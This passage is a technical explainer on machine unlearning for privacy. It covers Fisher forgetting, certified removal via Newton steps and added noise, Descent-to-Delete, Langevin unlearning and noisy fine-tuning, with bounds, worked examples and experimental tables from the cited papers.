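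The data used to compute the Fisher information, F, also mattered. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed F from the correctly labelled photographs, the stiff directions mostly captured the real task. When they used a sample of all the photographs, the separation across the whole network broke down. This favours computing F on the retain set, as Fisher forgetting does, though a real retain set also contains many memorised records. They stress that removing flat directions doesn't let developers delete individual records. Fisher forgetting has a similar limitation, because its noise affects every record that relies on a flat weight, whether or not anyone asked to delete it.

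Fisher forgetting assumes that the weights a forgotten record shifted matter little to the retained data. This assumption fails when the retained data include a near-duplicate of that record, though usually without harm. The near-duplicate makes the loss on the retained data more sensitive to those weights, so they get less noise. But if the two records agree, there is hardly any shift to hide, because a retrained model would have learned almost the same thing from the near-duplicate. The harder case is two similar records that push the weights in opposite directions, such as two nearly identical photographs with different labels. Then the forgotten record shifts weights that also matter to the retained one, so there is a shift to hide but little noise to hide it.

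Experiments with other unlearning methods show that deletion can affect similar records. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports that unlearning some training texts also reduced a language model's memorization of similar training texts that were not targeted for removal. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), several methods that removed the class "aquarium fish" from an image classifier noticeably lowered its accuracy on the four other classes of fish. The paper's own method largely avoided this loss.

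Shared features are the most serious problem for the premise. One record among many barely moves a stiff weight, and a little noise hides the shift. A hundred records can move it much further, and a whole class may have helped create the feature. Golatkar and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits from the same seed, one with and one without the digit 5. Some filters had specialised in 5s and differed between the networks, while others stayed identical, which supports the premise for part of the network. But they also found that the bound on remaining information grows with the size of the forget set.

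Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested this more broadly by choosing forget sets of 3,000 images that overlapped to different degrees with the retain set in the network's internal representation. Every method they tried matched retraining less closely when the overlap was high. Most methods also did worse when the network had memorised the forgotten images more strongly. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about memorisation. They prove for a small network that more memorisation can make forgetting easier, because memorised records share less curvature with the others.

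The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Zhao and colleagues measure how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one, and a strongly memorised record leaves a larger difference to remove. Chang and Khanna ask whether training that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set can move the model away from the original solution at all. In the two-weight model, a memorised outlier causes a large shift, but in a weight where the noise needed to hide it does little harm to performance on the retained data.

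### Experiments on faces and small photographs

Golatkar and colleagues tested their methods on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities that they assembled. They pre-trained a small convolutional network on related images, fine-tuned it, and then tried to make it forget either 100 images of one class or the whole class. The table compares Fisher forgetting with retraining, with the retrained model first in each pair of percentages.

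| Task | Test error | Error on forget set | Error on retain set | Bound on remaining information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 10.3% / 14.5% | 15.3% / 8.0% | 0% / 4.8% | 3,300 |
| Lacuna-10, whole class | 18.4% / 21.0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 3.3% | 13,200 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 14.6% / 19.8% | 19.3% / 23.3% | 0% / 8.0% | 33,400 |
| CIFAR-10, whole class | 21.1% / 23.7% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2.6% | 458,100 |

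The ideal error on the forget set is the retrained model's error, which for 100 images is far below 100%. A network that has never seen these photographs of a celebrity still recognises most of them because it has seen others of the same person. After Fisher forgetting, the error on the 100 Lacuna photographs was 8.0%, about half the retrained model's. Part of that error came from general damage, since the network also misclassified 4.8% of the photographs it was supposed to keep. On CIFAR-10, the forget-set error was closer to the ideal, at 23.3% against 19.3%, but the network also misclassified 8.0% of the retained images, while the retrained model misclassified none.

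Variational forgetting gave similar results on Lacuna-10. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, its error was 6.3% on the forget set and 8.8% on the retain set, so the noise hurt accuracy on the retained images at least as much as on the forgotten ones. These figures are averages over three runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

An error of 100% on a whole class is weak evidence that the network has forgotten it, because a developer can get that result by deleting the network's output for the class and leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Relearning time is a better test. It is the number of passes over the data a scrubbed network needs before its loss on the forgotten images falls below a set level. Networks treated with simple methods, such as deleting the output or training on random labels, relearned the images quickly, so the information was probably still in the weights. After Fisher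 or variational forgetting, relearning took longer and came closer to the time needed by a network that has never seen the images. Some of the delay may be due to the general damage from the noise, which leaves the network in a worse starting position.

Training on random labels also made the network's predictions unusually uncertain on the images it was supposed to forget, so those images were easier to pick out. Golatkar and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

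### What a bound in nats is worth as privacy

After a toy logistic regression was made to forget one cluster of points, less than 1 nat of information about the cluster remained. The bounds for the networks run from 3,300 to 458,100 nats. Part of the gap comes from differences in method. In the toy example, Golatkar and colleagues moved the weights before adding noise, and they trained the model 100 times to estimate how its weights vary between seeds. For the networks, they only added noise, and they computed the local bound from a single seed, although the theory requires an average over seeds.

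The KL divergence, measured in nats, limits how well an attacker can tell a scrubbed model from the reference. The attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states two standard upper bounds on this distance, √(KL/2) from Pinsker's inequality and √(1 − e^(−KL)) from the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter up to about 1.59 nats. The last column of the table shows the exact distance for Gaussian noise when the attacker knows both weights before the noise is added.

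| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | Exact value for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| 1 | 71% | 80% | 52% |
| 2 | 100% | 93% | 68% |
| 5 | none | 99.7% | 89% |
| 3,300 | none | practically 100% | practically 100% |

From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's inequality places no limit on an attacker's advantage over guessing. The other limit always stays below 100%, but by 5 nats it is so close that the gap hardly matters. Even the toy example's "less than 1 nat" would allow a 71-point advantage.

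Because the noise is Gaussian, nats can also be converted directly to the ε of differential privacy. In the two-weight example, 0.05 nats in the flat weight corresponds to ε ≈ 1.2 at δ = 0.00001, and 5 nats in the stiff weight to ε ≈ 18. These figures hold only for a shift of exactly 1. A certificate would require a proven limit on the shift, which Fisher forgetting doesn't provide.

Without the assumption of Gaussian noise, the KL divergence can be small even when the risk is serious, because it is an average. For example, a scrubbing method might leave an unmistakable trace of the deleted record in one model out of 100, while the reference produces the same trace once in a million. The divergence is then only 0.08 nats, but the trace is 10,000 times as likely under scrubbing as under the reference, which at any small δ requires ε ≈ 9.2. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL bound into differential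 privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(KL/2), so getting a δ of 0.00001 this way would need a divergence of at most 0.0000000002 nats.

A large bound, however, is not evidence of a leak. Whether a given record was in the training data is a yes-or-no question, and its answer carries at most 0.69 nats, so a bound of 3,300 nats is too loose to show whether the weights reveal it. The bound also adds up small differences over all the weights. The Fisher information differs slightly between the original and the retrained network, so the two receive slightly different noise. If the noise variances differ by 10%, each weight adds about 0.0023 nats, and a million weights add 2,300 nats even when w and w′ are the same.

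The bound also doesn't give developers a practical way to certify each deletion, because Golatkar and colleagues needed the retrained weights w′ to compute it. A developer who has those weights could publish the retrained model and would have no use for the scrubbed one. The bound can still help researchers compare methods.

### Moving the weights first

Fisher forgetting uses only noise to hide the distance between the original and the retrained weights. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) found that this distance was large, and that the noise needed to hide it also erased much of what the network had learned from the retain set. They correct this by first moving the weights towards the retrained ones, then adding less noise. In the two-weight example, reducing the stiff weight's shift from 1 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 5 nats to 0.05 with no extra noise.

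A Newton step could in principle make this move. But it divides by the curvature, which is zero in many directions when a network has more weights than training examples. The retained data don't determine where training ends up along those directions, so knowing the curvature is not enough to predict it.

Golatkar and colleagues instead use an approximation called the neural tangent kernel. Fine-tuning usually changes a pre-trained network only a little, so its outputs are roughly a linear function of the change in weights. For a linear model, they can calculate the weights that training would reach with and without the forget set, and they shift the real weights by the difference. To calculate this shift, they take the forgotten records' gradients, which are the directions in which those records push the weights, and remove every part that the retained records' gradients could also produce.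 In the linear approximation, the shift therefore leaves the outputs on the retained records unchanged. This separates forgotten from retained information more strictly than comparing curvatures does.

The linear model predicted the direction of the move well but usually underestimated its length, so the method rescales the move. It then adds noise with covariance λF⁻¹ to hide the remaining error.

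The tests used 500 training images from five classes, of which the network had to forget 25. On both CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, its errors on the forget, retain and test sets fell within the range of retrained models, as did the success rate of a simple membership inference attack. The network also took longer to relearn the forgotten images than it did after Fisher forgetting, which could forget as much only by causing far more errors on retained and test images.

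The 2020 paper also bounds what an attacker can learn from the network's outputs alone. This bound depends on the number of queries instead of the number of weights. For a single query at the same accuracy, it was much smaller than the bound for an attacker who sees the weights. Two networks can have quite different weights and still give nearly the same outputs. But querying with images from the forget set revealed more than querying with other images. It remained an open question whether unlimited queries would reveal as much as the weights.

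The main limitation is computation. The method needs a table whose number of entries is the number of retained images times the number of classes, squared. For 50,000 images in ten classes, the table would have 250 billion entries and take up about a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, avoid the table by changing how the network is trained. They assume that some "core" data, such as a public image collection, will never need deleting. They train one group of weights on the core data in the usual way. They train a second group, the user weights, on everything else, and these affect the output only linearly. The loss is quadratic in the user weights and has a single minimum, so a Newton step would take them exactly to their retrained values. The method approximates that step by gradient descent and adds a little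 noise to hide the error. If all users withdraw their data, the developer can set the user weights to zero.

In the experiments, the network forgot 10% of its training data in ten successive requests. Each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining. Unlike Fisher forgetting, the method produced a model close to a retrained one on error rates, relearning time and a membership attack. Its accuracy on several image datasets was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

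This version adds the same amount of noise to every user weight. Once the move is accurate, the remaining error is apparently so small that where the noise goes matters much less. The method achieves this by restricting what can be deleted and how the network can learn. It cannot delete records in the core data, and its guarantee relies on a penalty on large weights that lowers accuracy as it grows. Golatkar and colleagues write that removing information efficiently from ordinary deep networks "still remains an unsolved problem at large".

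## Correcting the model, then hiding the remaining error with noise

Golatkar and colleagues later moved the weights towards those of the retrained model before adding noise, but they could not prove how close the weights get for ordinary deep networks. For simpler models, this can be proved. The developer corrects the model, derives an upper limit on the residual error (the gap between the corrected and retrained models), and adds enough noise to hide a gap of that size. If the limit is correct, an (ε, δ) guarantee follows much as it does for a noisy mean.

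### Why a small error can give the record away

At the exact minimum of a model's loss, the gradient is zero and no small change to the weights would lower the loss. Anyone who has the retained data can check this. A corrected model that narrowly misses the minimum has a small nonzero gradient, called the gradient residual. Its length shows how far off the correction was, and its direction depends on which record the developer deleted.

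In the earlier linear model, where only record 7 uses feature 7, an imperfect deletion of that record leaves a gradient that points along weight 7. A better correction shortens the gradient but doesn't change its direction. This is why "certified removal does not follow from the Newton update alone" (*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, 2026).

### The Newton step and its error

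Guo and colleagues work with linear models, which score a record by a weighted sum of its features. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum is the loss over n records and the second term is a penalty on large weights. Here λ sets the strength of that penalty and has nothing to do with the λ of Fisher forgetting.

At the trained weights w*, the gradient over all the records is zero. If the deleted record contributes Δ to that gradient, the retained records must contribute −Δ. The Newton step uses this to estimate where retraining would end:

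w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian of the retained loss at w*. The step treats the retained loss as a parabola and jumps to its lowest point.

With squared error, the loss is a parabola, so the step is exact and needs no noise. In the earlier example of averaging 1,000 numbers, the step gives the same answer as subtracting the removed number from the total.

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, has a loss whose curvature changes from place to place, so the step misses slightly. To limit the miss, Guo and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1 and that no record's loss has a gradient longer than C. A third constant, γ, limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The deleted record's contribution Δ then has length at most 2C, half of it from the record's loss and half from its share of the penalty. The penalty also gives the retained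 loss a curvature of at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Over a step of length s, the curvature changes by at most γ(n − 1)s, which puts the gradient off by at most γ(n − 1)s². Inserting the longest possible step gives

‖gradient residual‖ ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4 are valid choices, and the limit becomes 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With n = 100,000 and λ = 0.01, the step is at most 0.002 long and the residual is at most 0.1. That residual is small here because it is the slope of a sum over 99,999 records. The sum has a curvature of at least 1,000, so the corrected weights lie within 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 of the retrained ones.

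### Noise in the training loss

Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random linear term, bᵀw, to the training loss. The developer draws the vector b once, before training, and keeps it secret.

The proof compares two draws of b. Suppose the developer trained with b and then corrected the model, leaving a residual u. The corrected weights exactly minimize the retained loss with b − u in place of b. The developer could therefore have reached the same weights by drawing b and deleting the record, or by drawing b − u and never having the record. If the two draws are almost equally likely for every residual up to the limit, an observer cannot reliably tell which happened.

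Let r be the limit on the residual. If b comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = c · r/ε,

the method satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal with δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.00001, c is about 4.88, so with r = 0.1 and ε = 1 the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.49.

Instead drawing b from a distribution with density proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/r) achieves δ = 0, but this requires much more noise when the model has many weights. With 784 weights, one for each pixel of a small image, b would have an average length of about 78, compared with about 14 for the normal distribution.

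Noise of 0.49 does little harm to the model. The curvature of the loss is at least 1,000, so a typical draw of the noise moves each weight by at most about 0.0005.

### Noise on the output

Sekhari and colleagues use the same Newton step but leave the original training free of noise and add Gaussian noise to the corrected weights. For m deletions they prove that

residual error ≤ 2ML²m²/(λ³n²),

where L limits the gradients and M limits how fast the Hessian changes. This error takes the place of the sensitivity in the standard Gaussian formula. The developer doesn't need to keep the training data for this, only the Hessian and the model, because people supply their own records when they ask for deletion.

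*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) revisits this mechanism and adds a version with Laplace noise that achieves δ = 0.

Differential privacy could also protect such a model by adding noise to its weights, but without a correction the noise has to cover the full shift in the weights that one record can cause. That shift is at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)), which shrinks as 1/n. The Newton step removes the main part of the shift and leaves an error proportional to the shift's square, which shrinks as 1/n². The table shows both limits for the logistic regression above, with λ = 0.01, and the noise that the Gaussian formula requires at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

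| Records | Largest shift, no correction | Largest error after Newton step | Noise, no correction | Noise after Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0097 | 0.00048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 0.00097 | 0.0000048 |

With a million records, the correction reduces the noise 200-fold. With 1,000 records, the worst-case limit on the error is higher with the correction than without it, even though the corrected model may well be closer to the retrained one. The break-even point is about 5,000 records, but it rises to about 500,000 at λ = 0.001 because the error after the Newton step grows with 1/λ³. This is a problem because the λ that gives the most accurate model is often small. Heinzler and colleagues found that when λ was small, noise set by such worst-case limits left a classifier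 of handwritten digits performing little better than random guessing.

The same comparison explains the deletion capacities given earlier. Noise added to d weights has a length proportional to √d. Without a correction, the noise grows with √d · m/n, so about n/√d deletions are possible for a fixed loss of accuracy. After a Newton step, the noise grows with √d · m²/n², which allows about n/d^(1/4) deletions.

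### Many small steps instead of one large one

A Newton step requires the developer to build and invert a matrix with d² entries. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) uses ordinary gradient descent instead. After a deletion, the developer takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the retained data, starting from the current weights, and adds Gaussian noise to the result before publishing it.

For a convex loss with enough curvature, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the retrained weights by a factor q below 1. In the logistic regression with 100,000 records, the best fixed step size gives q ≈ 0.926. The distance is at most 0.002 at the start and at most 0.0001 after 39 steps, which matches the bound for one Newton step. Another 39 steps would make it 20 times smaller. The developer can therefore choose between more computation and more noise, whereas a single Newton step leaves a fixed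 error. But every gradient step requires a full pass over the retained data.

### How the errors add up

Deletion requests keep arriving, and each correction starts from a model that is already slightly wrong. In Guo and colleagues' method the errors accumulate, because the update uses only the gradient of the record being deleted and does not correct the residuals from earlier deletions. After T deletions the residual can be as large as T · r. In the example, noise of 0.49 is enough to hide the residual from one deletion, but hiding the worst-case residual from 100 deletions would take noise of 49.

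Deleting 100 records in one batch takes less computation than deleting them one at a time, but it would raise the worst-case limit from 10 to about 1,000, because the limit grows with the square of the batch size. A batch takes one long step using a single Hessian, while separate deletions recompute the Hessian after every short step.

The noise allows a total residual of up to σε/c. The developer adds up the residuals as deletions come in and, once the total exceeds this limit, retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a fresh b.

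This would happen very often if every deletion counted at its worst-case value. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a tighter limit from the retained data and the actual Newton step:

γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖,

where X is the table of retained records. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, this limit was several orders of magnitude below the worst case, and the true residual was much smaller still. Typical digits used up little of the allowance and oddly shaped ones a lot, since an outlier has more influence on the weights.

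With this tighter accounting, the method can handle many deletions. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features of a million photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and churches. At ε = 1, the model supported more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The noise and the stronger penalty on large weights reduced the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

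*Descent-to-Delete* avoids the accumulation because its gradient steps use the loss on all the retained data, so they also shrink the error left by earlier deletions. In the example, each deletion adds a shift of at most 0.002, and the 39 steps then divide the total error by 20. The remaining error never exceeds about 0.000105, however many requests arrive, as long as the dataset stays roughly the same size.

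This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the weights from before the noise was added and starts the next correction from them. The certificate doesn't cover those hidden weights, so the person whose data was deleted has to trust that they never leak. A developer who keeps only the published model has to start each correction from noisy weights, which takes more computation.

Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, worked out how much more. They study models with about as many parameters as records, where people withdraw a fixed fraction of the records one at a time. Each Newton step uses the gradient over all the retained data, so errors do not accumulate as they do in Guo and colleagues' method. The table shows how many Newton steps per deletion are enough to keep both the certificate and the model's accuracy.

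| What the developer keeps | Certificate for each published model | Certificate for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 | 3 |

If a certificate covers the whole sequence, an observer who sees all the models published after deletions can hardly distinguish them from a series of retrained models. This partly addresses the earlier concern that certified unlearning doesn't limit what several models reveal together. But for the same residual error, the noise must grow with the square root of the number of deletions, so 100 deletions need ten times as much noise as one. The sequence also starts only after the first deletion, so the certificate doesn't cover comparisons with the original model. The results hold for all but a small share of datasets, which Shang and colleagues exclude because extreme data could push the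 error past its limits.

### Records designed to be deleted

Guo and colleagues' allowance applies whatever people's reasons for requesting deletion, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) consider an attacker who contributes altered records and later asks the company to delete them. The attacker leaves the labels unchanged and makes small changes to the features, chosen to maximise each record's influence on the weights. Each deletion then uses up a large share of the allowance, so the company has to retrain sooner.

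On the task with 3s and 8s, the company could normally process 132 deletions between retrainings, but only about eight with poisoned records. Poisoning shortened the interval by 67% to 79% on three other datasets. With less noise and a weaker penalty on large weights, the first poisoned request forced the company to retrain.

The attack is hard to notice beforehand because the poisoned model was about as accurate as a clean one (95.5% versus 95.4%). It also doesn't require the company's data, since attackers who designed their records using similar images did just as well as those who had the real training set.

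The privacy guarantee still holds under the attack, because the company retrains whenever the allowance runs out. But the company loses the saving in computation that was its reason for using unlearning. To defend against the attack, it could reject records with unusually large influence, but some honest people's records also have large influence, and those people may have the most reason to want deletion. More noise or a stronger penalty would make the model less sensitive to any one record, usually at the expense of accuracy.

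Marchant and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt the method to *Descent-to-Delete* and to Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm. But those two fix their noise in advance for the worst case, so they keep no running total that an attacker could push to its limit. That security requires much more noise than ordinary records would need.

### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees require the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single minimum. The penalty on large weights usually ensures this. Without strong convexity, a deletion could move the retrained weights arbitrarily far from the original ones. The proofs also require bounded gradients, to limit each record's influence, and the Newton methods require a Hessian that changes smoothly.

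These conditions can conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gradients of a strongly convex loss keep growing away from its minimum, so they can be bounded only if the weights are too. The basic proofs also assume that the trained model is the exact minimum, but Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues both show that the proofs can allow for a small training error. Computers also add rounding errors. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) measures these separately for Newton steps in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and checks the computed weights, instead of the ideal ones, against the retrained model.

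### Deep networks

Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Where the curvature is close to zero or negative, the Newton step may be enormous or increase the loss. Retraining may also end in a different minimum.

Zhang and colleagues try to extend the certificate to such networks with two changes. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which keeps the Newton step under control, and they force the weights to stay within a distance R of zero. They can then prove that

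residual error ≤ 2R(MR + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest curvature and M again limits how fast the Hessian changes.

This formula contains neither the number of records nor the number of deletions, so the limit no longer falls as the dataset grows, and the advantage of 1/n² over 1/n is lost. A more basic problem is that λ_min is typically negative in a non-convex network, which makes the limit larger than 2R. Any two sets of weights within a distance R of zero are at most 2R apart, so a developer could claim a limit of 2R without changing the model. The proof therefore does not show that the correction reduces the error.

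The measurements are consistent with this. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the calculated limit fell from 35,078 at λ = 0 to 44 at λ = 10,000, while the measured distance to the retrained weights stayed at about 26. At λ = 10,000 the Newton step is close to zero, so 26 must be roughly the distance from the original model to the retrained one. The correction seems to have brought the weights hardly any closer to the retrained ones. On the forgotten images, the original network scored 88.0 for accuracy, the unlearned one 87.8 and the retrained one 82.7.

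Even the limit of 44 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 210 to every weight for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which would make the network useless. Zhang and colleagues instead report results at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee rules out practically no attack. They also set the constants for the smoothness of the loss by hand, since nobody knows the true values for a real network, and acknowledge that this makes the stated ε imprecise. Their faster version, which estimates the Newton step from samples, adds another term to the limit. They later corrected that term after finding they had misread an earlier result, and it no longer vanishes as λ grows.

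A more reliable option is to certify only the convex part of the network. Guo and colleagues' scene classifier used features from a large network that others had trained on public images, and only the linear layer on top had to be updated when data was deleted. This works if nobody ever asks for any of the public data to be deleted.

If the features come from private data, the developer can train the feature network with differential privacy and use certified removal for the last layer. The total ε is the sum of the two values. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1 and support for ten deletions, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained with differential privacy throughout. The last layer needs much less noise than it would under full differential privacy, and it can partly compensate for the noisy features.

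Other researchers approximate the Newton step using only the most important weights, or replace the network's loss with a mixture of linear approximations. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes both approaches but reports that existing methods for non-convex models typically use noisy fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the retained data while adding noise.

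## Noisy further training on the retained data

A developer who corrects a deep network in one step has to prove that the step ends near the retrained weights, which nobody can do for most deep networks. Noisy fine-tuning avoids the need for this proof. The developer keeps training the model on the retain set and adds random noise at every step. If a second model that never saw the forget set received the same treatment, the fresh noise at each step would make the two models' starting points matter less and less. Once the two models' distributions are close enough, the first model has unlearned the forget set.

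### How repeated noise hides the starting point

Suppose the two models differ by 1 in a single weight. The loss on the retained data is a parabola, and each training step brings the two weights 10% closer together. The developer then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Steps | Remaining gap | Accumulated noise (standard deviation) | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 78 |
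| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The noise levels off at 0.23 because each step also shrinks the noise from earlier steps, but the gap between the two models keeps falling. *Descent-to-Delete* would work equally well here, since taking 30 steps without noise and then adding noise of 0.23 once gives the same final distribution. Adding noise at every step is more useful when nobody can prove that training brings the two models closer together.

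Noisy further training relies on a result from differential privacy called privacy amplification by stochastic post-processing. Post-processing cannot make two outputs easier to tell apart, and adding noise during post-processing makes it harder.

The proof divides the gap between the models into pieces and uses the noise added at each step to hide one piece. Hiding a piece of length a with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ adds αa²/(2σ²) to the bound on the Rényi divergence, where α is the order of the divergence. Because this amount grows with the square of the length, hiding many small pieces adds less than hiding one large one. With σ = 0.1, hiding a gap of 1 all at once adds 50α, while hiding it in 100 pieces of 0.01 adds 0.5α in total. This works even if training never brings the models closer, as long as it doesn't push them apart. But after those 100 steps, the accumulated noise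 has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the original gap.

### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, use the same noisy training before and after a deletion. Each step is

w ← Π(w − η∇f(w) + √(2η) · σ · W),

where η is the step size, f is the average loss, W is standard Gaussian noise, and Π moves the weights back to within a fixed distance of zero if they have gone beyond it. If the developer also clips each record's gradient, meaning that any gradient above a set length is shortened to that length, this is DP-SGD without mini-batches.

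Because of the noise, training never settles on one set of weights. It settles into a distribution, and Chien and colleagues prove that each dataset has exactly one such distribution, wherever training starts. For two datasets that differ in one record, the Rényi divergence between the distributions is at most some ε₀. This is the differential privacy guarantee of the original training. After a deletion, the developer runs K more steps on the new dataset, and the model moves from the old distribution towards the new one:

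ε ≤ ε₀ · exp(−(r₁ + … + r_K)/α),

where each rate r is positive and never falls below a fixed minimum. Earlier work had described "privacy erosion", in which the guarantee weakens as training goes on. Chien and colleagues call the reverse process "privacy recuperation".

If r/α is 0.1 at every step, reducing ε from 8 to 0.5 takes 28 steps, and reducing it from 1 to 0.5 takes seven. More noise in the original training therefore reduces the number of steps needed for later deletions, but it lowers the model's accuracy from the start. If ε₀ is already at the target, no steps are necessary, which is the earlier result that a private model needs no unlearning. These ε values are Rényi values, and converting them to the usual ε adds about 0.6 at α = 20 and δ = 0.00001. Further steps don't reduce that added amount. A larger α reduces it but also slows the decay.

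The developer has to choose the noise before knowing what people will ask to delete. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses Langevin unlearning as a baseline and keeps its noise at the scale set during training, so only the number of steps can change from one request to the next. In the same comparison, the noise for *Descent-to-Delete* varies with the size of each request.

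Chien and colleagues also model a deletion as replacing the deleted record with another, so the certificate doesn't hide a change in the size of the dataset.

The guarantee requires limits on how steep the loss is, which clipping can enforce, and on how quickly its gradient changes. The guarantee also requires a log-Sobolev inequality, which roughly means that noisy training reaches its final distribution at a guaranteed speed from any starting point. A strongly convex loss easily satisfies this. If the loss has two deep valleys, the guaranteed speed may be extremely slow, because the noise rarely carries the weights over the ridge between them.

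Keeping the weights within a fixed distance of zero ensures a nonzero speed even for a non-convex loss, so in theory the guarantee covers neural networks. But the constants are unknown or very loose, and Chien and colleagues tested the method only on logistic regression. There, one unlearning step was enough to achieve a satisfactory guarantee and accuracy comparable to retraining. The method also balanced privacy, accuracy and computation better than *Descent-to-Delete*.

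*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to mini-batches for strongly convex losses. If each step multiplies the gap by 0.99, a full-batch method reduces it by 1% per pass over the data. With 10,000 records in batches of 100, one pass contains 100 steps and reduces the gap by 63%. But each record has more influence in a smaller batch, so the initial gap may be larger.

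### Adding data that nobody will withdraw

Langevin unlearning assumes that any record may be the subject of a deletion request. *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* (2026) assumes that part of the training data is public and will never be the subject of one. It finds that the public data make unlearning more efficient without additional noise.

The reason is clearest in Chien and colleagues' bound, where ε₀ is inversely proportional to the square of the number of records. Suppose a developer has 1,000 private records and adds 9,000 public ones. Each private record's share of the loss falls to a tenth of what it was, so ε₀ can fall by a factor of about 100 with the same noise. At the rate used above, this saves 46 unlearning steps.

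The public data also affect what the model learns. If the private records have a mean of 0.4 and the public ones a mean of 0.7, the combined mean is 0.67, which is a poor estimate for the private group. *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* quantifies how much performance may suffer when the two kinds of data differ. Public data therefore help most when they resemble the private data, but a developer who has such public data may have less need for the private data.

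### Clipping instead of assumptions about the loss

Koloskova and colleagues certify noisy fine-tuning without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. The original training needs no noise. When a request arrives, the developer clips the trained weights ŵ to length C₀ and then repeats a noisy step on the retain set:

w₀ = clip(ŵ, C₀)

w_(t+1) = w_t − γ(clip(g_t, C₁) + λw_t) + noise,

where g_t is the gradient on the retained data, γ is the step size and λ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

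Clipping provides every limit that the proof needs. Two clipped models are at most 2C₀ apart. Their gradients could point in opposite directions, so each step may add up to 2γC₁ to the gap. Weight decay multiplies the gap by 1 − γλ, and the noise hides a piece a_t of what remains. After T steps, the pieces have to cover everything:

Σ (1 − γλ)^(T−1−t) · a_t = (1 − γλ)^T · 2C₀ + Σ (1 − γλ)^(T−1−t) · 2γC₁,

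where the sums run from t = 0 to T − 1. The Rényi divergence is then at most Σ αa_t²/(2σ²). This is the version given by Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, who corrected a small indexing error in the original proof.

The equation also shows how much noise the certificate requires. Let B be the greatest length that the weights could have after the last step if nobody added noise. With the cheapest choice of pieces, the noise accumulated in each weight needs a standard deviation of at least

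B · √(2α/ε_R),

where ε_R is the permitted Rényi divergence. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best α is about 24.5, and the noise in each single weight is then 9.8 times B, the greatest possible length of the whole list of weights. In a network with a million weights, the noise as a whole is about 9,800 times as long as everything that the original training and the noisy steps together contribute. The developer can make the noise smaller by choosing tighter clipping limits, but that shrinks the trained weights by the same factor.

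Noise on this scale overwhelms what the network has learned, so its accuracy falls sharply during the noisy steps. The developer then has to rebuild accuracy with further training on the retain set, which can be done without noise or clipping because post-processing preserves the certificate.

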